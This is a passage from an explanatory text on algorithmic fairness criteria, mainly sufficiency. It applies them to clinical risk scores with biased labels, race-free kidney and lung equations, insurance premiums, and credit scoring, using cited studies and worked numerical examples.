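For a yes-or-no outcome, the formula gives each group a straight line relating the true rate to the recorded rate. If the groups' error rates differ, their lines differ and meet at one point at most. A score that satisfies sufficiency for the recorded outcome therefore violates it for the true outcome, except perhaps at a single recorded rate.

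If the error rates are the same in both groups, the lines coincide and sufficiency for the recorded outcome guarantees sufficiency for the true one, but calibration still fails. If doctors missed half of all cases in men as well, everyone with a score of 6% would have a true risk of 12%, and the clinic would wrongly leave both sexes untreated. It could fix this by doubling every score, but only if it knew how many cases doctors miss.

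### A penalty that corrects for label bias

Zhang and colleagues propose a method for training a score on biased records so that it satisfies sufficiency for the true outcome. It requires estimates of each group's error rates, and works as follows:

1. Train the score on the recorded outcomes in the usual way.
2. Train two small additional models to estimate the true outcome, one from the score alone and the other from the score and the group. The error rates translate each estimate of the true outcome into a prediction of what the records will show, so the models can learn without seeing the true outcome.
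3. Measure how much better the second model does than the first, again correcting for the error rates. If it does better, the group still helps to predict the true outcome.
4. Adjust the score to reduce both its prediction error and this difference, then repeat.

The difference in step 3 estimates the amount of information, I, that the group adds about the true outcome once we know the score. Benger and Ligett used the same quantity to measure violations of sufficiency. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a yes-or-no outcome, the sufficiency gap is at most √(I/2), with I in natural units, so the gap shrinks to zero as I does. The developer needs group membership for training, but a doctor can use the finished score without it.

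They tested the method on eight datasets, none of them medical. In four, they deliberately corrupted one group's labels, at a rate of 75% in three datasets and 40% in the bar exam data. The table shows the sufficiency gap for the true outcome under one type of corruption. The figures in brackets measure how well the score ranks people, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Outcome | Ordinary training | With the penalty | Trained on the true labels |
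|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 0.029 (0.899) | 0.016 (0.903) | 0.013 (0.919) |
| Income in three bands | 0.040 (0.731) | 0.033 (0.736) | 0.003 (0.854) |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.108 (0.581) | 0.072 (0.708) | 0.018 (0.838) |
| Rate of violent crime in a community | 0.075 (0.741) | 0.065 (0.748) | 0.046 (0.825) |

The penalty reduced the gap in all four cases without making the ranking worse, but it came close to the result with true labels only in the first. The largest reduction in any test was 7.2 percentage points, from 0.100 to 0.028, on census incomes with three-quarters of the women's labels wrong. A small gap can also be misleading. On the bar exam data, one score trained with the penalty had a gap of only 0.050 but ranked people much worse than guessing would (0.257).

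These tests favoured the method, because the researchers knew the exact error rates and used true labels to choose the best version of each model. With estimated error rates, the penalty generally still reduced the gap but improved accuracy less. The other four datasets contained real labelling errors. In three of them, ordinary training already left a gap below 0.01, so there was almost nothing to correct. The fourth had only 856 students, and even a model trained on the true labels had a gap of 0.05, so chance could explain most of the remaining gap.

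The assumption that errors depend only on a patient's sex and true condition is also doubtful in medicine, because doctors are more likely to miss a mild or unusual case than an obvious one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their correction would be biased if errors also depended on symptoms. They add that nobody can estimate the error rates from the biased records without further information or assumptions.

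### Race in clinical scores

According to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026), at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity. Since 2019, medical societies have removed race from their standard equations for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies kept race in their calculators for chest surgery and bone fractures because they judged that removing it would reduce accuracy disproportionately, and that this would be unfair to underserved groups.

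The case for keeping race in medical risk scores is the same as the earlier threshold argument. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) reports that Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani questioned the usual reasons for removing race, including that it is a social construct and not a biological cause of disease. But a feature needs only a statistical association with the outcome to improve a forecast, whatever explains the association. If two groups with the same test results have different risks, a score that ignores the difference will be too high for one group or too low for the other.

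This argument assumes that the recorded outcome is the right one. Including race in the programme score improved its forecast of cost but made it a worse guide to health. Whether race belongs in a score therefore depends partly on which outcome the score predicts and how accurately that outcome is recorded.

*Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) describes a score for patients in hospital with heart failure that gives a Black patient a lower risk of dying in hospital than an otherwise identical patient of another race. An evaluation would have to establish whether Black patients really do die less often than otherwise identical patients. If they do, removing race from the score would overstate their risk relative to other patients'. Hospitals count deaths on their wards reliably, so ordinary label bias is less of a concern. But a doctor deciding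 who needs more intensive care may also care about deaths after discharge, which this outcome leaves out.

### Two kidney equations without race

Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood, and lower estimates indicate worse function. In 2021, American researchers refitted the standard equation without race, and a European group published another equation that doesn't use race. In *Kidney function and kidney failure prediction in a large multiethnic population*, Diao, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) compared both with two older equations in 1.9 million Israeli adults, most of whom they followed for about ten years.

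All four equations ranked patients about equally well by their risk of kidney failure, with scores between 0.846 and 0.862 on the scale used above. But the American race-free equation classified 8.5% of adults as having chronic kidney disease, while the European one classified 10.8%, a difference of roughly 44,000 people in this population. The two older equations, which use race, gave 9.4% and 10.1%.

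Removing race therefore leaves open which level of kidney function an equation should report, and that level affects referrals, drug doses and transplant lists. The choice of equation also matters more for some groups than others. It changed the share of people counted as ill by up to 0.7 percentage points among those born in East Sub-Saharan Africa and 5.8 among those born in Central Europe. To test sufficiency, we would need to know whether patients from different groups with the same estimate later have kidney failure at the same rate.

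That test would also use flawed labels. Diao and colleagues define kidney failure as starting dialysis or receiving a transplant, and they note that this misses patients who needed treatment but did not get or accept it. If one group has less access to dialysis, its recorded rate of kidney failure will be too low.

### What counts as a healthy lung

Lung tests compare the air a patient can blow out in one second with the amount expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The equations that doctors used from 2012 also included race and gave a lower expected amount for Black patients. Because patients were compared with healthy people of their own race, healthy people had about the same range of scores in every group, which is a form of independence. But if pollution or dangerous work has damaged the lungs of many Black people, including those in the reference group, the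 equations count some of that damage as normal.

The equations that replaced them in 2022 average over four racial groups. Using survey data on 9,878 American adults, Adibi and Sadatsafavi find that the new equations move the expected value for Black adults 62% of the way towards the old expected value for white adults. Using the new equations amounts to assuming that 62% of the difference in lung function comes from harmful social and environmental conditions, although their developers did not set out to assume anything about the cause.

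Suppose the old equations gave an expected value of 3.0 litres for a Black patient and 3.5 for a similar white patient. The new expected value is 3.0 + 0.62 × 0.5 = 3.31 litres for both. A Black patient who blows out 2.6 litres was at 87% of the expected value and is now at 79%. If a clinic investigates everyone below 80%, this patient now gets a diagnosis that the old equations might have delayed. But an employer who uses the same cut-off for firefighters would now reject him. In 1978, American regulators required an adjustment for race in cotton mills to prevent this kind of exclusion.

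Researchers can find out which equations give the better score for treatment by checking whether Black and white patients with the same score later become ill or die at the same rate. Adibi and Sadatsafavi point out that clinical researchers used tests like this, which are close to sufficiency, long before computer scientists defined the criterion. The two fields have had little contact since, and none of the seven medical society reports that Adibi and Sadatsafavi examined cited the main research on algorithmic fairness.

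### What we need to know about the outcome

Before relying on a test of sufficiency, a hospital needs to know whether the recorded outcome is the one its decision depends on. No statistical test on the cost records could have shown that the programme should be looking for illness, because that depends on what the programme is for.

The hospital also needs outside evidence about errors in the records it is checking. Mhasawade and colleagues' method requires at least one unbiased proxy, and how to detect bias without one is an open question. If such a proxy depends only on the true outcome, a score that violates sufficiency for the proxy must also violate it for the true outcome. Satisfying sufficiency for the proxy is weaker evidence, because random errors can hide a difference between groups. If a blood test detects half of all heart disease in both sexes, true rates of 8% and 12% will appear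 as 4% and 6%, which are harder to tell apart in a small sample.

Testing some patients thoroughly, whether or not a doctor suspects disease, would give more direct evidence. If the hospital tested 1,000 men and 1,000 women who all score 6%, it could estimate the difference between the two groups' true disease rates to within about 2.6 percentage points, which would be enough to detect the difference between 8% and 12%.

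The hospital can settle many treatment decisions with only rough knowledge of the errors. Suppose it knows that doctors miss a quarter of heart disease cases in men and between a quarter and a half in women. If the treatment threshold is a true risk of 10%, the hospital should treat men and women who score above 7.5%, since their true risk is above 10%. It should not treat men who score below 7.5% or women who score below 5%, since their true risk is below 10%, even if doctors miss half of all cases in women. The decision depends on the exact share of missed cases only for women who score between 5% and 7.5%, so those are the patients to test first.

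## Insurance premiums and loans

An insurance premium is a score that customers have to pay. Sufficiency requires that customers who pay the same premium can expect the same cover for their money, whatever group they belong to. A lender uses a credit score to grant or refuse a loan, and never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Actuarial fairness

Insurers have long had a standard of their own. A premium is actuarially fair if it equals the customer's risk, meaning the average cost of the claims that customer can expect to make in a year. Baumann and Loi (2023), in *Fairness and Risk*, write this as

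E(Yᵢ) = Dᵢ for every customer i,

where Yᵢ is the cost of the customer's claims and Dᵢ is the premium. If all premiums meet this standard, everyone who pays 800 has expected claims of 800. Any group of people who pay 800 then has average expected claims of 800 too, so the premiums satisfy sufficiency.

Premiums can satisfy sufficiency without being actuarially fair. If an insurer adds 25% to everyone's expected claims to cover its costs and make a profit, every premium exceeds the customer's expected claims, but customers who pay 1,000 have expected claims of 800 in every group. Errors can also cancel out within groups. If half the men and half the women who pay 800 have expected claims of 400, and the rest have expected claims of 1,200, sufficiency holds even though each of them pays 400 too much or too little.

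An unequal mark-up violates sufficiency. Suppose women compare prices less often than men, and the insurer takes advantage by adding 60% to women's expected claims but 25% to men's. A premium of 1,000 then corresponds to expected claims of 625 for women and 800 for men. An auditor who checked only the insurer's risk forecasts would find nothing wrong, so she needs to check the prices.

An auditor cannot test actuarial fairness directly, because nobody can observe a single driver's expected claims. Comparing drivers with the same recorded features is uninformative if the insurer sets prices from those features, because such drivers automatically pay the same premium. The auditor can instead compare people who pay the same premium, since she can observe both the premium and the group's average claims.

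### Baumann and Loi's argument for sufficiency

Baumann and Loi think sufficiency is the right standard for private insurers, as well as a way of detecting unfair prices. A customer pays for a promise to cover future losses, and Baumann and Loi measure the value of that promise by the customer's expected claims. Suppose men and women both pay $800 a year, but the men's expected claims are twice as high. Baumann and Loi compare the insurer to a baker who sells men twice as much bread as women for the same money. The insurer discriminates against women under the definition that Loi and Heitz used for film recommendations.

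The comparison with bread is imperfect, because needing more cover doesn't make anyone better off. The men's advantage is that they pay less for each unit of cover, which still seems unfair if the insurer has no good reason for it.

Baumann and Loi assume that customers of private insurance agree to share only bad luck. Under this arrangement, called chance solidarity, people with similar risks pay similar premiums, and those who have no accident pay for those who do. Baumann and Loi also assume that private insurance does not need risk solidarity, in which low-risk people subsidise high-risk people, or income solidarity, in which the rich subsidise the poor.

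### Their case against independence and separation

Independence would require men and women to pay the same average premium even if their average risks differ. Baumann and Loi object that this conflicts with Aristotle's principle of treating like cases alike, if "like" means "equally risky".

Suppose low-risk drivers have expected claims of 300 and high-risk drivers 900. Group 1 has two low-risk drivers and one high-risk driver, and group 2 has one low-risk driver and two high-risk drivers. Let L be the premium for every low-risk driver and H the premium for every high-risk driver. Equal average premiums require

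(2L + H)/3 = (L + 2H)/3, and so L = H.

The insurer would have to charge everyone the same premium, which is known as community rating, and it would break even at 600. Low-risk drivers would pay twice their expected claims, and they would leave if they could buy cheaper cover elsewhere or go without. The insurer would then have to charge the remaining drivers 900. Community rating therefore usually needs a law that makes low-risk people take part.

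An insurer could avoid community rating if one group had a type of driver that the other lacked. For example, if group 1 also had one very safe driver, the insurer could charge the other drivers their expected claims and charge the safe driver 1,300 to equalize the groups' averages. Baumann and Loi call this deeply unfair.

Separation compares the premiums of people who turn out to have the same claims. But claims depend heavily on luck, and most drivers make none in a given year. Suppose low-risk drivers have a 5% chance of a claim of 1,000, high-risk drivers have a 20% chance, and each pays a premium equal to their expected claims, 50 or 200. If 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 are low-risk, drivers without a claim pay an average of about 76 in group 1 and 166 in group 2. Separation fails even though every premium is actuarially fair, because drivers who go a year without a claim can still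 differ in risk.

Separation doesn't require that drivers without accidents pay nothing, which Baumann and Loi also rightly say would be absurd. Community rating, for example, satisfies separation because everyone pays the same. Baumann and Loi's stronger point is that insurance exists so that what people pay doesn't depend on who has the accident, which makes actual claims a poor basis for deciding whose premiums should be equal.

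### If the healthy or the rich should subsidise others

Many countries want health insurance to do more than spread the risk of bad luck. Baumann and Loi accept that justice may require this, and that a state may fund health care from taxes or make everyone buy basic cover at a uniform price. Under such a scheme, a violation of sufficiency may be intended. If the six drivers above were patients who each paid a premium of 600, average expected claims would be 500 in group 1 and 700 in group 2, so the sicker group would get 200 more in cover, on average, for the same premium.

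Income solidarity can have the same effect. If everyone pays 5% of their income for health insurance, people who pay 1,000 all earn 20,000, but their health may differ widely. If one group is less healthy at the same income, its members will have higher claims at the same premium. A regulator who wants this redistribution would have no reason to correct the difference.

Society may also want to share some risks, such as inherited disease, but not others, such as fast driving. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) study such compromises in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*. In their model, an insurer sorts customers into price classes and can then charge one class extra to pay for a rebate to another. If regulators want the classes to have similar shares of each protected group, the insurer may have to merge people with different risks. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich calculate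 how similar these shares can become before some premiums can no longer match individual risk.

They also point out that an insurer's customers may differ from the population a regulator has in mind. A surcharge of 50 on low-risk people pays for a rebate of 50 to high-risk people if the two groups are the same size, but an insurer whose customers are 60% high-risk would lose an average of 10 per customer.

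### Testing whether equal premiums buy equal cover

An insurer can test for sufficiency by sorting customers into bands by premium and comparing the groups' average claims within each band. Baumann and Loi did this using records of 678,013 French motor insurance policies. They used 80% of the data to build a pricing model from features such as the driver's age and the car's power, and kept the rest for testing. They compared owners of cars less than ten years old with owners of older cars.

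The model without the car's age as an input put owners of newer cars at a statistically significant disadvantage. Adding it removed the systematic difference and slightly reduced the average error, from 0.59 to 0.58 on a standard measure. A car's age is not a protected trait, so the example demonstrates the method but doesn't show whether French insurers treat women or minorities fairly.

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, as Baumann and Loi acknowledge. Drivers in these data make about one claim per ten years of cover. If two groups have the same underlying claim rate of 10%, and each has 1,000 one-year policies at a given premium, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 2.8 percentage points between their observed rates. With 10,000 policies in each group, the gap could still be 0.9 points. A small insurer could therefore overcharge one group by a tenth and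 still pass the test. Claims also vary in size, which makes differences in cost even harder to detect.

### Correcting the premiums

Denuit and colleagues also require premiums to match average claims in each group, which is calibration within groups. They call such premiums multicalibrated. This requirement rules out the 25% mark-up, but they apply it to premiums before adding commissions and general expenses.

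In theory, the insurer can correct its premiums by replacing each one with the average claims of people who had the same old premium and the same trait. If customers charged 500 have average claims of 450 in one group and 600 in the other, their new premiums are 450 and 600. Denuit and colleagues prove that, if the averages are exact, this correction never makes predictions worse on any standard measure of error for predicting averages.

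They also propose a more cautious version of the multicalibration algorithm, because real groups may be too small to give reliable averages. In each of ten premium bands, it combines a group's average error with the average error for everyone. The group's error has a weight of w/(w + c), where w is the amount of data on the group and c is a number the insurer chooses. The insurer changes the group's premiums by a fifth of the combined error, and repeats this until the largest change is at most 1% of the premium.

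For example, suppose premiums in a band are 50 too low overall and 100 too low for a group with 100 policy-years of data. If c is 300, the group's own error gets a weight of 0.25, and the combined error is 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 50 = 62.5. A group with more policy-years would get a correction closer to its own error.

A test of the method on nearly the same French records grouped cars into three age bands. Correcting the premiums in the same way for everyone reduced the prediction error by 6.7%. Taking the car's age into account reduced it by only another 0.3%, although it removed most of the remaining differences between the age bands. The premiums also ranked customers by risk somewhat less well, and the ranking measure fell from 0.724 to 0.688. Making the premiums fair between the groups therefore did little harm in this test, but most of the gain in accuracy came from fixing errors that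 all the groups shared.

### What insurance rules ask for

Insurance law often restricts the information that companies may use, regardless of the results. Europe's ban on pricing by sex, for example, can make sufficiency impossible. As Denuit and colleagues explain, insurers may still use a car's engine power, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars, because power affects claims. They may not use a feature correlated with sex that has no effect on claims.

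*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) sorts the pricing rules of major jurisdictions by the kind of fairness they are meant to achieve. Some American rules are based on results. A 2021 Colorado law, which covers insurers' use of outside consumer data and of algorithms that rely on it, treats a disproportionately negative result for a protected group as unfair if it exceeds what losses and other insurance costs can reasonably explain. Like independence, this test compares results across groups, but it allows differences that reflect risk, which brings it closer to sufficiency.

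In 2024, New York's insurance regulator told insurers to check for disproportionate effects on protected groups if they use such data or AI. An insurer that finds such an effect must justify it and look for a less discriminatory alternative. The regulator's suggested statistics include ratios of approval rates between groups, so an insurer may have to justify a disparity even if its premiums satisfy sufficiency. Neither rule uses equal claims at equal premiums as the general test of fairness.

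### Credit scores under different lending rules

In *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan compare lending rules using American credit scores from 2003 for 174,047 people in four racial or ethnic groups. The outcome is whether a person had a serious payment problem over the next 18 months, such as being at least 90 days late on an account. The scores run from 0 to 100 and show a person's rank in the population, so a score of 20 is higher than a fifth of all scores.

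The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) gives the share of each racial or ethnic group in the lowest-scoring fifth of the population. If a lender refused only the people in that fifth, it would approve 88% of Asian people, 84% of white people, 70% of Hispanic people and 47% of Black people. Independence would require the lender to make these rates equal by using different cut-offs for different groups.

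In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) calculated profits from the same source as *Classification*, which does not give them. They assumed that a lender breaks even on people with an 82% chance of avoiding a serious payment problem, so a bad loan loses about 4.6 times what a good one earns.

| Lending rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| The most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
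| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal approval rates among people who repay | 92.8% |
| Separation | 80.2% |
| Independence | 69.8% |

These are the lender's total profits, not its profits from each group. They are only illustrative, because people miss payments on some account much more often than they default on a particular new loan. Hardt, Price and Srebro put the chance of default on a new loan at about 2% for people at a common cut-off, where 18% have a payment problem on some account.

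Separation costs the lender much more than equalizing approval rates only among applicants who would repay. It also requires equal approval rates among applicants who would default, so the lender can't use its more accurate scores for white applicants to refuse a larger share of the white applicants who would default.

Assuming a higher cost for bad loans, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan find that the most profitable thresholds approve Asian repayers at twice the rate of Black repayers. They also find that, under independence, the lender approves Black defaulters at more than three times the rate of Asian defaulters.

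A lender earns almost as much with one threshold as with a separate threshold for each race. This is only weak evidence that race adds little to the score and that sufficiency holds, because a lender loses very little money when its threshold is slightly off the most profitable one.

### Repayment by race at equal scores

The Federal Reserve tested sufficiency more directly by comparing each group's payment problems with those of everyone who had the same score. Its results for Black borrowers were:

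| Measure | Actual rate of payment problems | Rate predicted from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Any account | 65.9% | 60.3% |
| New accounts | 21.7% | 18.3% |

Black borrowers had more payment problems than other people with the same credit scores, while Asian borrowers, married people and immigrants had fewer. Recent immigrants defaulted on new loans at a rate more than 25% lower than their scores predicted, on a measure that left out student loans and some other accounts.

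Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe the repayment curves for the racial groups as reasonably well aligned. That description fits the graph, but a difference of 5.6 percentage points is larger than the gap for COMPAS's higher-risk label.

When the Federal Reserve accounted for age, sex, marital status, neighbourhood and estimated income, the difference in repayment fell only from 5.6 points to 4.7. Black borrowers paid higher interest rates than white borrowers with similar scores, but loan terms, including interest rates, explained almost none of the difference. The data did not include wealth or employment history, so job loss or a lack of savings could account for much of the difference. As with the SAT, random errors in the scores could also contribute, because Black borrowers had an average score of 25.6, compared with 54.0 for white borrowers. The figures date from 2003 and 2004, and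 scores and lending have changed since then.

### Applicants whose repayment nobody sees

A lender has repayment records only for people it approved. Suppose it refuses everyone with a score of 0.4, and that 40% of group 1 but 85% of group 2 would repay at that score. The score badly underrates group 2, but no borrower has a score of 0.4, so the lender can't find the mistake in its records and can go on refusing the same good applicants for years.

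Repayment records can also mislead above the threshold if loan officers are stricter with one group, as the college was with one group's essays. Suppose 80% of applicants with a certain score would repay in group 1 and 70% in group 2, but the officers lend only to members of group 2 who have a steady job. If 80% of those borrowers repay, the records will show the same repayment rate for both groups. A second lender that bought the score and lent on it alone would discover the difference.

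The Federal Reserve's measure for any account avoids part of this problem, because someone refused by one lender may still have other debts. But its figures for new loans depend on lenders' choices. Only 17.9% of people in the lowest-scoring fifth got a new loan in the second half of 2003, and about 16% of those loans defaulted. The Federal Reserve thought the default rate would probably have been higher if lenders had approved more of these people.

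Researchers can sometimes use other loans to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson studied anonymised credit data on 50 million people and looked at how rejected mortgage applicants kept up with loans such as car loans. This works well if people behave similarly with both kinds of debt, though someone who can manage car payments may struggle once a mortgage is added. A lender could get better evidence by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, if it were willing to bear the losses.

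### When a lender knows less about some borrowers

Even with complete outcomes, a score that satisfies sufficiency can be much less informative about one group than another. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) find that American credit scores are less precise for historically under-served groups. They attribute this mainly to thin credit files, which contain few past loans, rather than to how companies build their models, and estimate that making scores equally precise would remove about half of the disparities in mortgage approval rates.

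To see how thin files cause harm, suppose two groups each have 100 applicants. In each group, half the applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 50% chance. A repaid loan earns the lender 100 and a default costs it 400, so the lender approves applicants whose chance of repaying is above 80%. In group 1, everyone has a full file, and the lender approves the 50 good applicants. In group 2, 60 people have thin files, and the lender can only estimate each one's chance as their average, 70%. It approves the 20 good applicants with full files and refuses the 30 good applicants with thin files.

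These scores are accurate on average and satisfy sufficiency. Unlike the redlining lender, which discarded useful information, this lender never had it. Multicalibration would not help, because nothing in the thin files distinguishes the creditworthy applicants from the rest. The lender would need new records, such as rent and bill payments, which the Federal Reserve suggested collecting to give a broader picture of recent immigrants.

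The lender will collect the records only if they are worth more to it than they cost. The 30 missed loans would earn an average of 50 each, so the records are worth 1,500 to the lender. If they cost 2,000, the lender will not collect them, and good applicants with thin files will still be refused loans.

Hardt, Price and Srebro argue that equalizing approval rates among repayers would shift the burden of this uncertainty to the lender, which can reduce it. In the example, their rule doubles the value of the records to 3,000, so the lender would buy them. But if the records cost more than 3,000 or don't exist, the cheapest way to comply is to refuse 30 of the good applicants in group 1, which would not help anyone in group 2.

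A regulator could instead require lenders to report how many repayers they approve in each group, or how well their scores rank people within it. Either figure would show the problem in group 2, which a test of sufficiency cannot detect. The regulator could then press lenders to accept rent records, or pay for the records itself, without changing the approval rules.
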